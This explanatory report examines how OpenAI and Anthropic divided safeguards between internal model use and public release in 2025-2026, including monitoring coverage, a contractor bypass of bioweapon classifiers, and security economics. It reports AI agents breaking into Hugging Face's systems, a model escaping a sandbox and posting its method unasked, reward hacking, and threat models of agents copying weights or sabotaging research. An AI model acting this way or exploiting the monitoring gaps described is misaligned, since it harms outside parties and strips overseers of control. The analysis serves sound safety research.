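# Why AI companies concentrate safeguards on public release rather than internal use

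## What internal use, external release and a safeguard budget are

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train and test each new model and use it for their own coding and research before customers can use it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for roughly six months before launching it in 2023, and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Some models are never released outside the company.

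Companies train the public version of a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit what accounts can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that models used inside the company face fewer restrictions, partly because their users are employees rather than strangers. Whether that is a mistake depends on what can go wrong at each stage, given who can use the model and what it can access.

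### One model from training to release

OpenAI published several accounts of the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, which makes Astra a convenient model to follow.

Training comes first. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code. Software scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to favour whatever scored well. Researchers set up the run and software supplies the tasks, so nobody chats with the model at this stage. Which systems the model can reach depends on how well the company has isolated the computers involved. In mid-2026, OpenAI's isolation was too weak, and agents (models that take many steps by themselves using tools such as a command line or a browser) broke into a third party's systems while working through a hacking test called ExploitGym.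 OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had no part in it, but some of Astra's training stopped for two weeks while OpenAI rebuilt its defences.

Capability tests overlap with training. Early results led OpenAI to announce on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which is the subject of its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. At this point, the company's own testers and some outsiders can use the model. The security firm Irregular tested Astra in sandboxes (computing environments that should have no route to other systems) without public internet access. This isolation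 matters because, in one expert-led test, Astra built a chain of attacks that broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath.

Staff use comes next. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, Astra first had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A period of restricted use followed, and then Astra became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. An agent inside the company can have access that no customer's chatbot has. Kwon and Casper list reading private code, writing to experimental code and launching training runs as forms of this access.

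OpenAI released Astra to customers on 3 September through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and its API. From then on, Astra could access whatever each customer connected to it. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned a later programme for vetted defenders.

Mythos Preview is a clearer example of early access for partners. Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic staff tools for a 24-hour alignment review, then opened it to staff on 24 February 2026. In April it gave a limited number of partners access for defensive cybersecurity, but did not put the model on general sale. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which became apparent only once staff were using the model.

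### The definitions

Internal use means that a developer runs a model, or has it run on its behalf, without offering it to customers. This includes training, testing and staff work. External release means making a model available to customers or the public through a product, an API or downloadable weights. The release boundary is the point where a model moves from internal use to external release.

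Internal use is an activity, so it can continue after a model's release. OpenAI's engineers were still using Astra internally when they ran it on their own code after 3 September. Delaney and colleagues similarly include public models that the developer runs in house with fewer filters or wider access. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead define it by task. They count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not outsiders can use it too.

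The usual definition in the literature is narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper narrow it further by excluding development, the phase in which tools are not yet operational. That exclusion is reasonable for a lawyer who wants to know when a duty begins, but it works badly for comparing safeguards. The agents that broke into another organisation's systems during the ExploitGym test were arguably still in development, so Kwon and Casper's definition would leave them out.

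A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe: a filter, a monitor, an access limit, isolation. Coverage is the share of a model's activity to which a given safeguard applies:

coverage = activity under the safeguard ÷ all of the model's activity

Monitoring coverage can be measured in runs, conversations or computing time, and the choice can change the result a good deal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its frontier models and on the largest training runs, and had left out some of the other runs in which models used tools. It gives no percentage for the gap. The new rule requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and of all of Astra's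 tool use.

A safeguard can have high coverage and still be weak. A blocking classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and stops those it classifies as dangerous, can prevent harm. Offline monitoring, the automated review of recorded activity, can cover the same conversations but detect the harm too late to prevent it.

The safeguard budget is the money, staff time, computing power and delay that a company spends on safeguards. Parts of it are public. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. One measured part of the automated search for ways around Astra's filters took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Two weeks without reinforcement learning and Anthropic's 24-hour hold also count toward the budget, as delay. Chip-hours and lost weeks have no obvious common unit, so any estimate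 of a company's total safeguard budget for internal use or for public release is rough at best.

### Four kinds of threat

Safeguards also differ in what they guard against.

| Threat | Typical safeguards | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Refusal training, blocking classifiers, account bans | No, there are no customers yet |
| Theft of the weights by outsiders | Encryption, access controls, limits on outgoing data | Yes |
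| Misuse by staff and other insiders | Vetting, access tiers, logging, blocking classifiers | Yes |
| Harmful acts by the model itself | Alignment training and tests, sandboxes, monitors that read its reasoning and actions | Yes |

The categories overlap, because a foreign government can recruit an employee and a model could in principle copy out its own weights. But the categories are good enough to show that the imbalance is not mainly in protection against theft.

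Companies already guard model weights before release. Stix and colleagues counted 20 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, drawn up at the 2024 summit in Seoul, include a promise to protect "unreleased model weights". OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions while the model was still in development. At Anthropic, a researcher's simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox. The model escaped, gained broad internet access, and posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Although the sandbox failed, the unreleased model's weights were on a separate system with extra security, and Anthropic reported no sign that the model could reach them.

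This makes theft a poor example of a threat that companies ignore until public release, though it doesn't prove that the weights would be safe from a determined state. Delaney and colleagues leave out theft by outsiders for a related reason: a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder.

The claimed imbalance is that companies spend heavily on stopping customers from misusing a model and much less on guarding against insiders and the model's own actions. Customer filters can also guard against insiders, because a classifier that blocks a customer's question about a pathogen would block the same question from an employee. A company that switches the classifier off for internal use therefore removes a safeguard against insiders, even if it built the classifier for customers. Sometimes there is a good reason to do this. Testers measuring how much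 a model could help someone make a weapon need a version that doesn't refuse, so developers keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards.

### Hard cases

AI companies pay contractors to rate a model's answers. Because these contractors are not employees and may work through another firm's platform, the test "exclusively for the developing organization" is hard to apply to them. But they run the model for the developer, so their use is internal, and a contractor who abuses the access is an insider. Anthropic's earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

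Internal use also includes an outside evaluator's testing of an unreleased model. Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, although its staff don't report to OpenAI. In such cases the tester is responsible for part of the protection, and OpenAI committed to recommending security controls to its testing partners. Government testers fit the definition slightly less well because they have their own purposes, but they are still not customers.

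Giving a partner early access to a model counts as external release. Anthropic used the term inconsistently in the same system card, writing that it "decided to release the model to a small number of partners" and, in a footnote, that "the model has not been released". By the definition above, it had released Mythos Preview, though narrowly, because the partners were using it for their own defensive work. A released model does not always have the full set of safeguards. Anthropic later issued a single model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with extra blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners, with some of those blocks lifted. Anthropic mentioned at the launch of Fable 5 that customers with early access had run their own tests on it. They still count as customers, unlike testers working for the developer.

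An unattended overnight training run is internal use because the developer is running the model. A definition based on access could easily miss it, since the run has no user in the ordinary sense. Customers cannot misuse the model during the run, and misuse by staff is unlikely unless somebody has tampered with the run. The remaining risk is that the model does something harmful with its tools, when the automated monitor may be the only oversight.

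An internal-only model is one that its developer uses but has no plan to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of TestGen-LLM, which Meta used only in house, on Instagram and Facebook code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for models that stay inside the company for their entire lifetime. If a company applies a safeguard only when it releases a model, that safeguard will never apply to an internal-only model, however capable it is, or to the helpful-only version of a public model.

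### What sets internal deployment apart

*AI Behind Closed Doors* is by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The short version on its website (2025) lists three features that distinguish internal deployment: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application.

Lower safeguards means a company can run a model before fully testing it or adding the protections that customers get. Safeguards often make a model somewhat less capable, and Stix and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in them for internal use. Privileged access covers who can use the model, from the whole company down to a few executives, and how deep their access goes. An employee who can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every request, could tell the model to serve that employee's own interests. Other AI systems may also use the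 model. Privileged application covers what the model is used for, from light office help to acting as a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on large projects, including the development of its successors.

The April 2025 primer calls its account of the safeguards speculative because outsiders could see so little. The disclosures of 2026 support that account on access and application, but the record on safeguards is more mixed. OpenAI built its monitor for misaligned behaviour for internal use first, and extended it to customers only with Astra's launch, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

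A single verdict on internal use would therefore hide differences between safeguards. The comparison has to establish which safeguards are missing before release and whether lower risk justifies omitting each one.

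## How safeguards were divided between internal use and release, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tend to describe their safeguard efforts in terms of computing power, weeks of delay, or engineers rather than money, which would be the most direct measure of how they divide those efforts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the nearest thing to a budget figure, a count of roughly 150 reassigned engineers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on having "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Neither source shows what share of the safeguard budget went to internal use.

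That leaves three imperfect substitutes: how much activity a safeguard covers, when it began to apply, and how many staff worked on it. A monitor can cover all activity and still catch little. Companies often describe a safeguard months after switching it on, so the date of a report may show only that the safeguard was running by then. Staff counts mix several kinds of work.

### The rules for internal use in 2025

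The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked AI companies what they required before "broad internal deployment", meaning wide use of a new model by their own staff. It published two rounds of answers, the first covering xAI, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

| Company | Risk management required for broad internal use | Safeguards required |
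|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal, but less strict than for release | Misuse filters, limits on helpful-only models, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all interactions, live monitoring |
| xAI | No formal requirements | Logs kept for at least 30 days |
| OpenAI | Extra safeguards for models that have reached "Critical" capability or are forecast to | Referred to the same answer |

Judging by their answers, Zhipu's rules look the strictest and xAI's the loosest. But the companies were describing their own rules, and Zhipu's answers don't prove that it was analysing every internal conversation.

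OpenAI didn't pick any of the listed safeguards. It pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds, and said it had no model at the Critical level, so the framework did not yet require the extra protections during development. That requirement might not have applied until around August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By then OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for months, so the formal rule was a poor guide to what the company did.

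The Future of Life Institute later added answers from a wider group that included Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's answer was unchanged. One of the other companies required the same risk management effort for internal use as for release, while another had no formal requirements. The timing of outside testing also varied. One company completed its external safety tests before broad internal use, and another completed them only afterwards. A third completed the external tests for hacking, scheming (secretly working against its developer) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) before broad internal use.

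Whether a new model was subject to any safeguards before staff used it therefore depended on which company had built it. The answers also describe rules, which a company may not apply everywhere, as Anthropic later found with its own classifiers.

### What Anthropic built for release

Anthropic's safeguards for customers were much more specific. In May 2025 it released its first models with blocking classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern was that someone with basic scientific training could use a model's advice to make or obtain such a weapon. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections Anthropic added.

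Alongside the blocking classifiers, Anthropic ran more powerful offline ones to search for jailbreaks, prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards. Customers with a legitimate need could get an exemption from the blocking after Anthropic manually vetted their organisation's legitimacy and information security. Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that worked across the whole subject. It also hired firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and prepared fixes that it could often make within ten days.

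Anthropic had already tested earlier versions of the classifiers in a public challenge, in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty came to $520 an hour at that pace. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat. Even so, Anthropic had put a lot of work into guarding against one threat from one group of users.

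The report's summary lists five ways for an attacker to get sustained help: a publicly available jailbreak, the attacker's own jailbreak, a jailbreak shared privately, an exemption meant for trusted users, and stolen weights. It does not include taking a job as a contractor who rates the model's answers.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the requirements in Anthropic's policy had until then dealt mainly with people who might misuse a model to cause severe harm. They wrote the report as practice for possible future requirements about harmful acts by the models themselves, a risk they rated as very low but not fully negligible.

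### The contractor gap

For eleven months after the classifiers went live for customers, they did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web examined the figures.

Roughly 50,000 people had this access between May 2025 and April 2026, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its term for the less sophisticated of the attackers it plans for in chemical and biological weapons. It thought such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance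 as a red-teamer, who tests a model's safeguards by attacking them.

The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both the blocking and the logging. No review process received the traffic, so anyone looking for misuse would have needed the raw transcripts.

This is the clearest evidence for the imbalance because it involves a choice as well as a mistake. Anthropic had chosen to let some internal traffic use a flag to bypass a filter that customers could bypass only after manual vetting. Giving contractors that flag was the mistake. There are good reasons to let a small team bypass the filter to measure what a model can do, but they don't extend to 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted itself.

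Anthropic then reviewed the whole period. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a human had sent and flagged harmful biological content, which produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve ordinary science or a weapon.

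The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. The review makes widespread misuse look unlikely, but the argument from length is weaker. The attacker in the May 2025 report asks dozens of questions over weeks, and a contractor could have spread those over many short conversations. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 alone for its first pass, so staff would never have seen a dangerous transcript that it failed to flag.

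Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), written while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August the company corrected that rating to low and added that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, running without biological blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. The incident was much smaller than the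 eleven-month gap, but contractors had again used a model without a safeguard that Anthropic considered necessary for customers.

### Monitoring and staff at Anthropic

Anthropic began some of its work on harmful acts by the model itself well before release. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in early 2025, it had been building tools to detect bad habits learned in reinforcement learning. These tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all training environments, the tasks and scoring software a model learns from.

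Anthropic's February 2026 report also describes automated offline monitoring of employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. Employees had access to Claude Opus 4.6, the model most used inside the company at the time, before customers did.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview described improved monitoring, including of reinforcement learning episodes. The company said it still hoped to improve its coverage of internal use. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but it thought the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

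The August report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, gave actual sampling rates for offline monitoring. thezvi quotes them in condensed form in *Anthropic Risk Report*. "Extended thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Internal activity | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from the most common agent software and most internal users | All |
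| Other responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and responses from the most common coding agents, where a tool call might have a significant effect | 25%, by a second monitor |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | An additional 0.02%, not consistently |
| Some non-coding uses | None, though Anthropic logs most of this traffic |

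Overall coverage depends heavily on how much work falls into each row. Counting only the first two rows, if the common agent software produced 90% of those responses, the first monitor would cover that 90% plus a twentieth of the other 10%, or 90.5% in total. If the software produced 60%, coverage would fall to 62%. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that "all" in the first row is compatible with quite large gaps elsewhere. The monitors also passed their most worrying finds to researchers, who read only about 50 agent records a week, one of the few numbers for human effort.

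By spring 2026 Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. In early April it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

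The 150 engineers were reassigned temporarily, and not all of them count as staff for internal safeguards. Some of the work contained agents inside the company. For example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run. Other work protected customer data, and the reliability work may have had little to do with safeguards. Anthropic did not give a matching figure for staff working on release safeguards, so the number is evidence of a shift in effort but not of how the total was divided between internal use and release.

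It is easier to tell which safeguards caused delays. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and openings for cheating. These delays came from safeguards on training, before any customer could use the resulting model. But Anthropic's caution over release also kept Mythos Preview off general sale, so even this comparison doesn't clearly separate the burden of internal safeguards from that of release safeguards.

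Anthropic wrote on 31 August that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially third-party evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but it usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It acknowledged this after incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later widened its search for similar cases from roughly 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million, which gives some idea of how much recorded activity a company has to cover.

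Within a month of disclosing the first incidents, Anthropic had added a classifier to its evaluations to block attempts to break out of the test environment. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer classifier. Offline monitoring now covered "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", so the July sampling rates understate how much Anthropic monitored by the end of the summer. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

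An outside review gives some reason for caution about these safeguards. In August Anthropic had raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with "low" as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

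METR's review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. But examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. High published coverage is therefore weak evidence that the company had the problem under control.

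### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI began its internal monitoring with staff use and extended it to much of training later. In March 2026 it published an account of how it monitored its employees' coding agents. Customers got equivalent monitoring only when Astra launched in September, about six months or more after OpenAI had applied it internally.

By July OpenAI was also restricting access inside the company. During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access and developed new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The pause protected OpenAI's own systems before a public launch was under consideration.

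*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the outside test began on 21 July. OpenAI acknowledged only that it had left out some of the runs in which models used tools. The two accounts may refer to slightly different dates, but in both, OpenAI monitored employees' coding sessions better than training, where no employee was watching each step.

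OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion. By 29 October, it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Coverage of these models' training therefore went from partial to full in about three months.

OpenAI also began to argue for earlier checks. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer would then have to justify its safeguards during training, well before the release decision. OpenAI described full safety cases, the rigorous evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal it was still working towards.

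By November, OpenAI was describing safeguards for every stage of a model's life. Its plan that month, *Managing frontier AI risk*, assigned sandboxes to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment to external deployment. Of the plan's headings for these stages, only the one for external deployment mentions misuse. That division makes sense for customers, since there are none before release, but it gives little information about protection against misuse by employees and contractors. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included monitoring of both training and internal deployment among its ways of measuring alignment.

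### How far the gap had narrowed

The evidence that companies concentrated safeguards on release is strongest for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic applied blocking classifiers to its customers' use from May 2025, while tens of thousands of contractors used the same models without them until April 2026. This example comes from one company, and the gap was partly accidental. But answers given to the Future of Life Institute in the same period show that xAI had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, and that Zhipu's internal requirements were less strict than its requirements for release.

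Safeguards against harmful acts by the model itself came in a different order. OpenAI monitored its own coding agents before it offered customers similar protection, and Anthropic was reviewing its training environments while it built its release classifiers. At both companies, coverage was weakest in parts of training and evaluation. An employee writing code with an agent was often better monitored than an automated test running overnight, so the gaps in coverage don't show a preference for external users over internal ones.

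By late 2026 much of that gap had closed. OpenAI reported full monitoring of training and evaluations for its most capable models, and Anthropic had gone from sampling much of its agent activity to monitoring most of it. The remaining difference was more in the type of safeguard. Anthropic ran blocking classifiers on its customers' traffic. Internally, it had blocking controls on evaluations, higher-risk training and the most autonomous agents, but for much of the rest it relied on offline monitoring, which comes too late to prevent the first harmful act.

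Anthropic had its own reason to go beyond equal safeguards for internal and external use. In its August risk assessment, it claimed that catastrophic harm from misalignment in external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage". If that is right, equal safeguards would still leave internal use with too little protection against this threat.

Other companies are harder to judge. Google DeepMind and xAI took part in the Future of Life Institute's survey, but their answers describe rules, not the share of activity either company monitored in 2026. Meta appears in neither set of answers. When Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap, it hoped that other developers would check their own systems for the same fault. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The evidence therefore establishes the narrowing for OpenAI and Anthropic, but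 not for the rest of the industry.

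## Why companies spend most on safeguards at release

AI companies have several plausible reasons to spend most on safeguards at release. Release gives vast numbers of strangers access to a model and is hard to undo. Failures after release harm the company more than internal failures do. Safeguards on internal use slow research. A launch also has a date, an owner and a checklist, while internal use often has none of these.

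Spending more on safeguards at release is justified if a dollar spent then prevents more harm to everyone than a dollar spent earlier. Reasons that show only that the company saves more money or trouble explain the imbalance without justifying it. The number of strangers who can use a released model and the difficulty of recalling it justify part of the imbalance, while the company's own losses and its launch checklist only explain it. Safeguards can also interfere with research, which can justify switching off particular safeguards in particular tests, but not leaving those tests unmonitored.

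Much of this is inference, because the economic research comes from banks, retailers and software vendors, and AI companies have said little about why they divide their budgets as they do.

### Strangers outnumber staff

A company chooses its employees, knows who they are and can dismiss them, but it knows far less about most of its customers. Kwon and Casper argue that this lets a company accept the risks of weaker internal safeguards in exchange for better performance. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, criticises companies for relying on pre-release tests, but grants that such tests suit cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the consumer. They would suit AI too if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

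A hypothetical example shows how much the number of users matters. If a model has 100 million customers and one in a million wants to use it for serious harm, it has 100 malicious customers. At the same rate, a staff of 5,000 would include an average of 0.005 malicious employees, which means about a 1 in 200 chance of having even one. For the two groups to pose equal risk, a malicious employee would have to do 20,000 times as much harm as a malicious customer, or more if hiring checks screen out some malicious applicants.

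An employee can do things a customer can't. Stix and colleagues describe a rogue employee who subtly alters the training data or evaluation metrics of the next model. This could create a backdoor that persists across generations of models and keeps them serving that employee's interests. Such access weakens the argument from numbers but doesn't refute it, because nobody has measured whether it makes an insider 20,000 times as dangerous as a customer. The argument also assumes that insiders are really screened, but many of the contractors who used Anthropic's models without filters were not.

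A bigger problem is that the number of people who can use a model doesn't determine the harm it could do by itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user. This risk depends on how many agents are running, how capable they are and which systems they can reach. METR says that misaligned agents inside a company could try to sabotage research, copy out their own weights and recruit human supporters, among other things, and that some of these risks could arise during training.

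Companies have good reason to put misuse filters on customer traffic first, because many strangers use their models after release, but this doesn't justify leaving training runs or automated tests unmonitored.

### Release is hard to undo

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Filters, account bans and monitoring all depend on the developer running the model, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can do very little about it, and this alone justifies heavy spending on safeguards just before release.

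The argument is much weaker for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which customers reach through an API or a product. The developer can tighten the filters overnight or withdraw the model. Withdrawal doesn't undo harm already done, and a company will presumably hesitate to cut off customers who have built software on the model. Still, METR points out that taking a model off a public API stops outsiders from misusing it, just as ending internal use stops insiders.

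METR argues that training a model is less reversible than releasing it. Once the weights exist, someone might steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. On this view, the company needs good security before it finishes training a dangerous model, however long it waits to release it. Companies already partly accept this, since they protect unreleased weights.

Internal use can do permanent damage in other ways. OpenAI could shut down the agents that had entered Hugging Face's systems, but it could not undo the intrusion. A backdoor in a model that helps train its successors might be very hard to remove by the time anyone finds it. Companies therefore have reason to spend on safeguards before any step they can't reverse, not only before release.

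### The company pays more for a failure after release

After a public failure, a company can face lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity. A failure in internal use may harm people outside the company who never learn where the harm came from. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that one party's decision imposes on others. For example, a factory that pollutes a river saves money on filters, while the town downstream pays for clean water.

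*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, applies this idea to computers. They write that systems are especially prone to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer from the failure. Their best example is card fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly get away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff grew careless, knowing that nobody would take complaints seriously. They also cite the economist Hal Varian on antivirus software. Someone might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack Microsoft.

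Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, argue that AI companies have good reasons to invest heavily in safety and reliability before a wide release, because this improves their reputation and makes the product more useful to customers. They conclude that these incentives are weaker for internal deployment. They infer this from what companies stand to gain, and offer no spending figures to support it.

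#### An invented example

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million harm by five percentage points. On average it prevents $5 million of harm, so society gains $3 million. Whether the company buys it depends on how much of the harm the company would bear.

| | Failure after release | Internal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, on average | $5 million | $5 million |
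| Share of the harm the company bears | 60% | 10% |
| Saving to the company | $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does the company buy it? | Yes | No |

The safeguard is worth the same to society in both columns. The company's decision changes once its share of the harm falls below 40%, because 40% of $5 million is $2 million, which is what the safeguard costs.

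Secrecy alone can make a company's share of the harm small. Suppose the company would bear 60% of the harm if outsiders traced an internal failure to it, and nothing otherwise. If outsiders trace one failure in six, the company bears 10% on average. A small share doesn't always lead to neglect, because a company that bears only 10% of the harm would still buy the safeguard if the possible harm were more than $400 million.

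#### The research on security investment

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, work out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They use three quantities: λ, the money the company loses in a breach; t, the probability that somebody attempts one; and v, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. The expected loss is then v × t × λ. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), with each extra dollar achieving less than the one before. The company's net benefit is

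[v − S(z, v)] × t × λ − z

and it should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by just one dollar. For two broad classes of the function S, this best amount never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, and it is usually much lower.

The λ in this formula is the company's own loss, so harm to outsiders counts only if it leads to a bill or a lost sale for the company. If a risk has an expected total harm of $10 million, a company that bears 60% of it has an expected loss of $6 million and should spend at most about $2.2 million on safeguards. A company that bears 10% should spend at most about $370,000.

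Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to concentrate on protecting information of middling vulnerability, because the most vulnerable information can cost too much to secure. Extended to a case they didn't study, their result could be another reason companies neglect internal systems. If thousands of agents in a research cluster have many possible routes to the internet, the first few million dollars spent on securing it may achieve little.

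Their model leaves out catastrophic losses, for which a company would no longer weigh risks by simple averages, and it isn't meant for protecting public assets. The 37% ceiling therefore doesn't show how much a company should spend to prevent an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon, for example. The model is useful here for describing how a company concerned with its own finances would budget for ordinary losses.

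Some companies do seem to budget this way. For *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed senior executives who decide on security spending. The executives gave little or no weight to externalities. The study also examined major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and found that companies took a wait-and-see approach, raising their spending immediately and significantly after a serious breach.

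#### Internal failures that become public

Some internal failures do hurt the company. Stolen weights are the clearest example, because the company loses something expensive to make and a rival may gain it. This may be why AI companies protected weights before release while giving less attention to what agents could do to outsiders. That explanation fits the companies' incentives well, but no company has given it as the reason.

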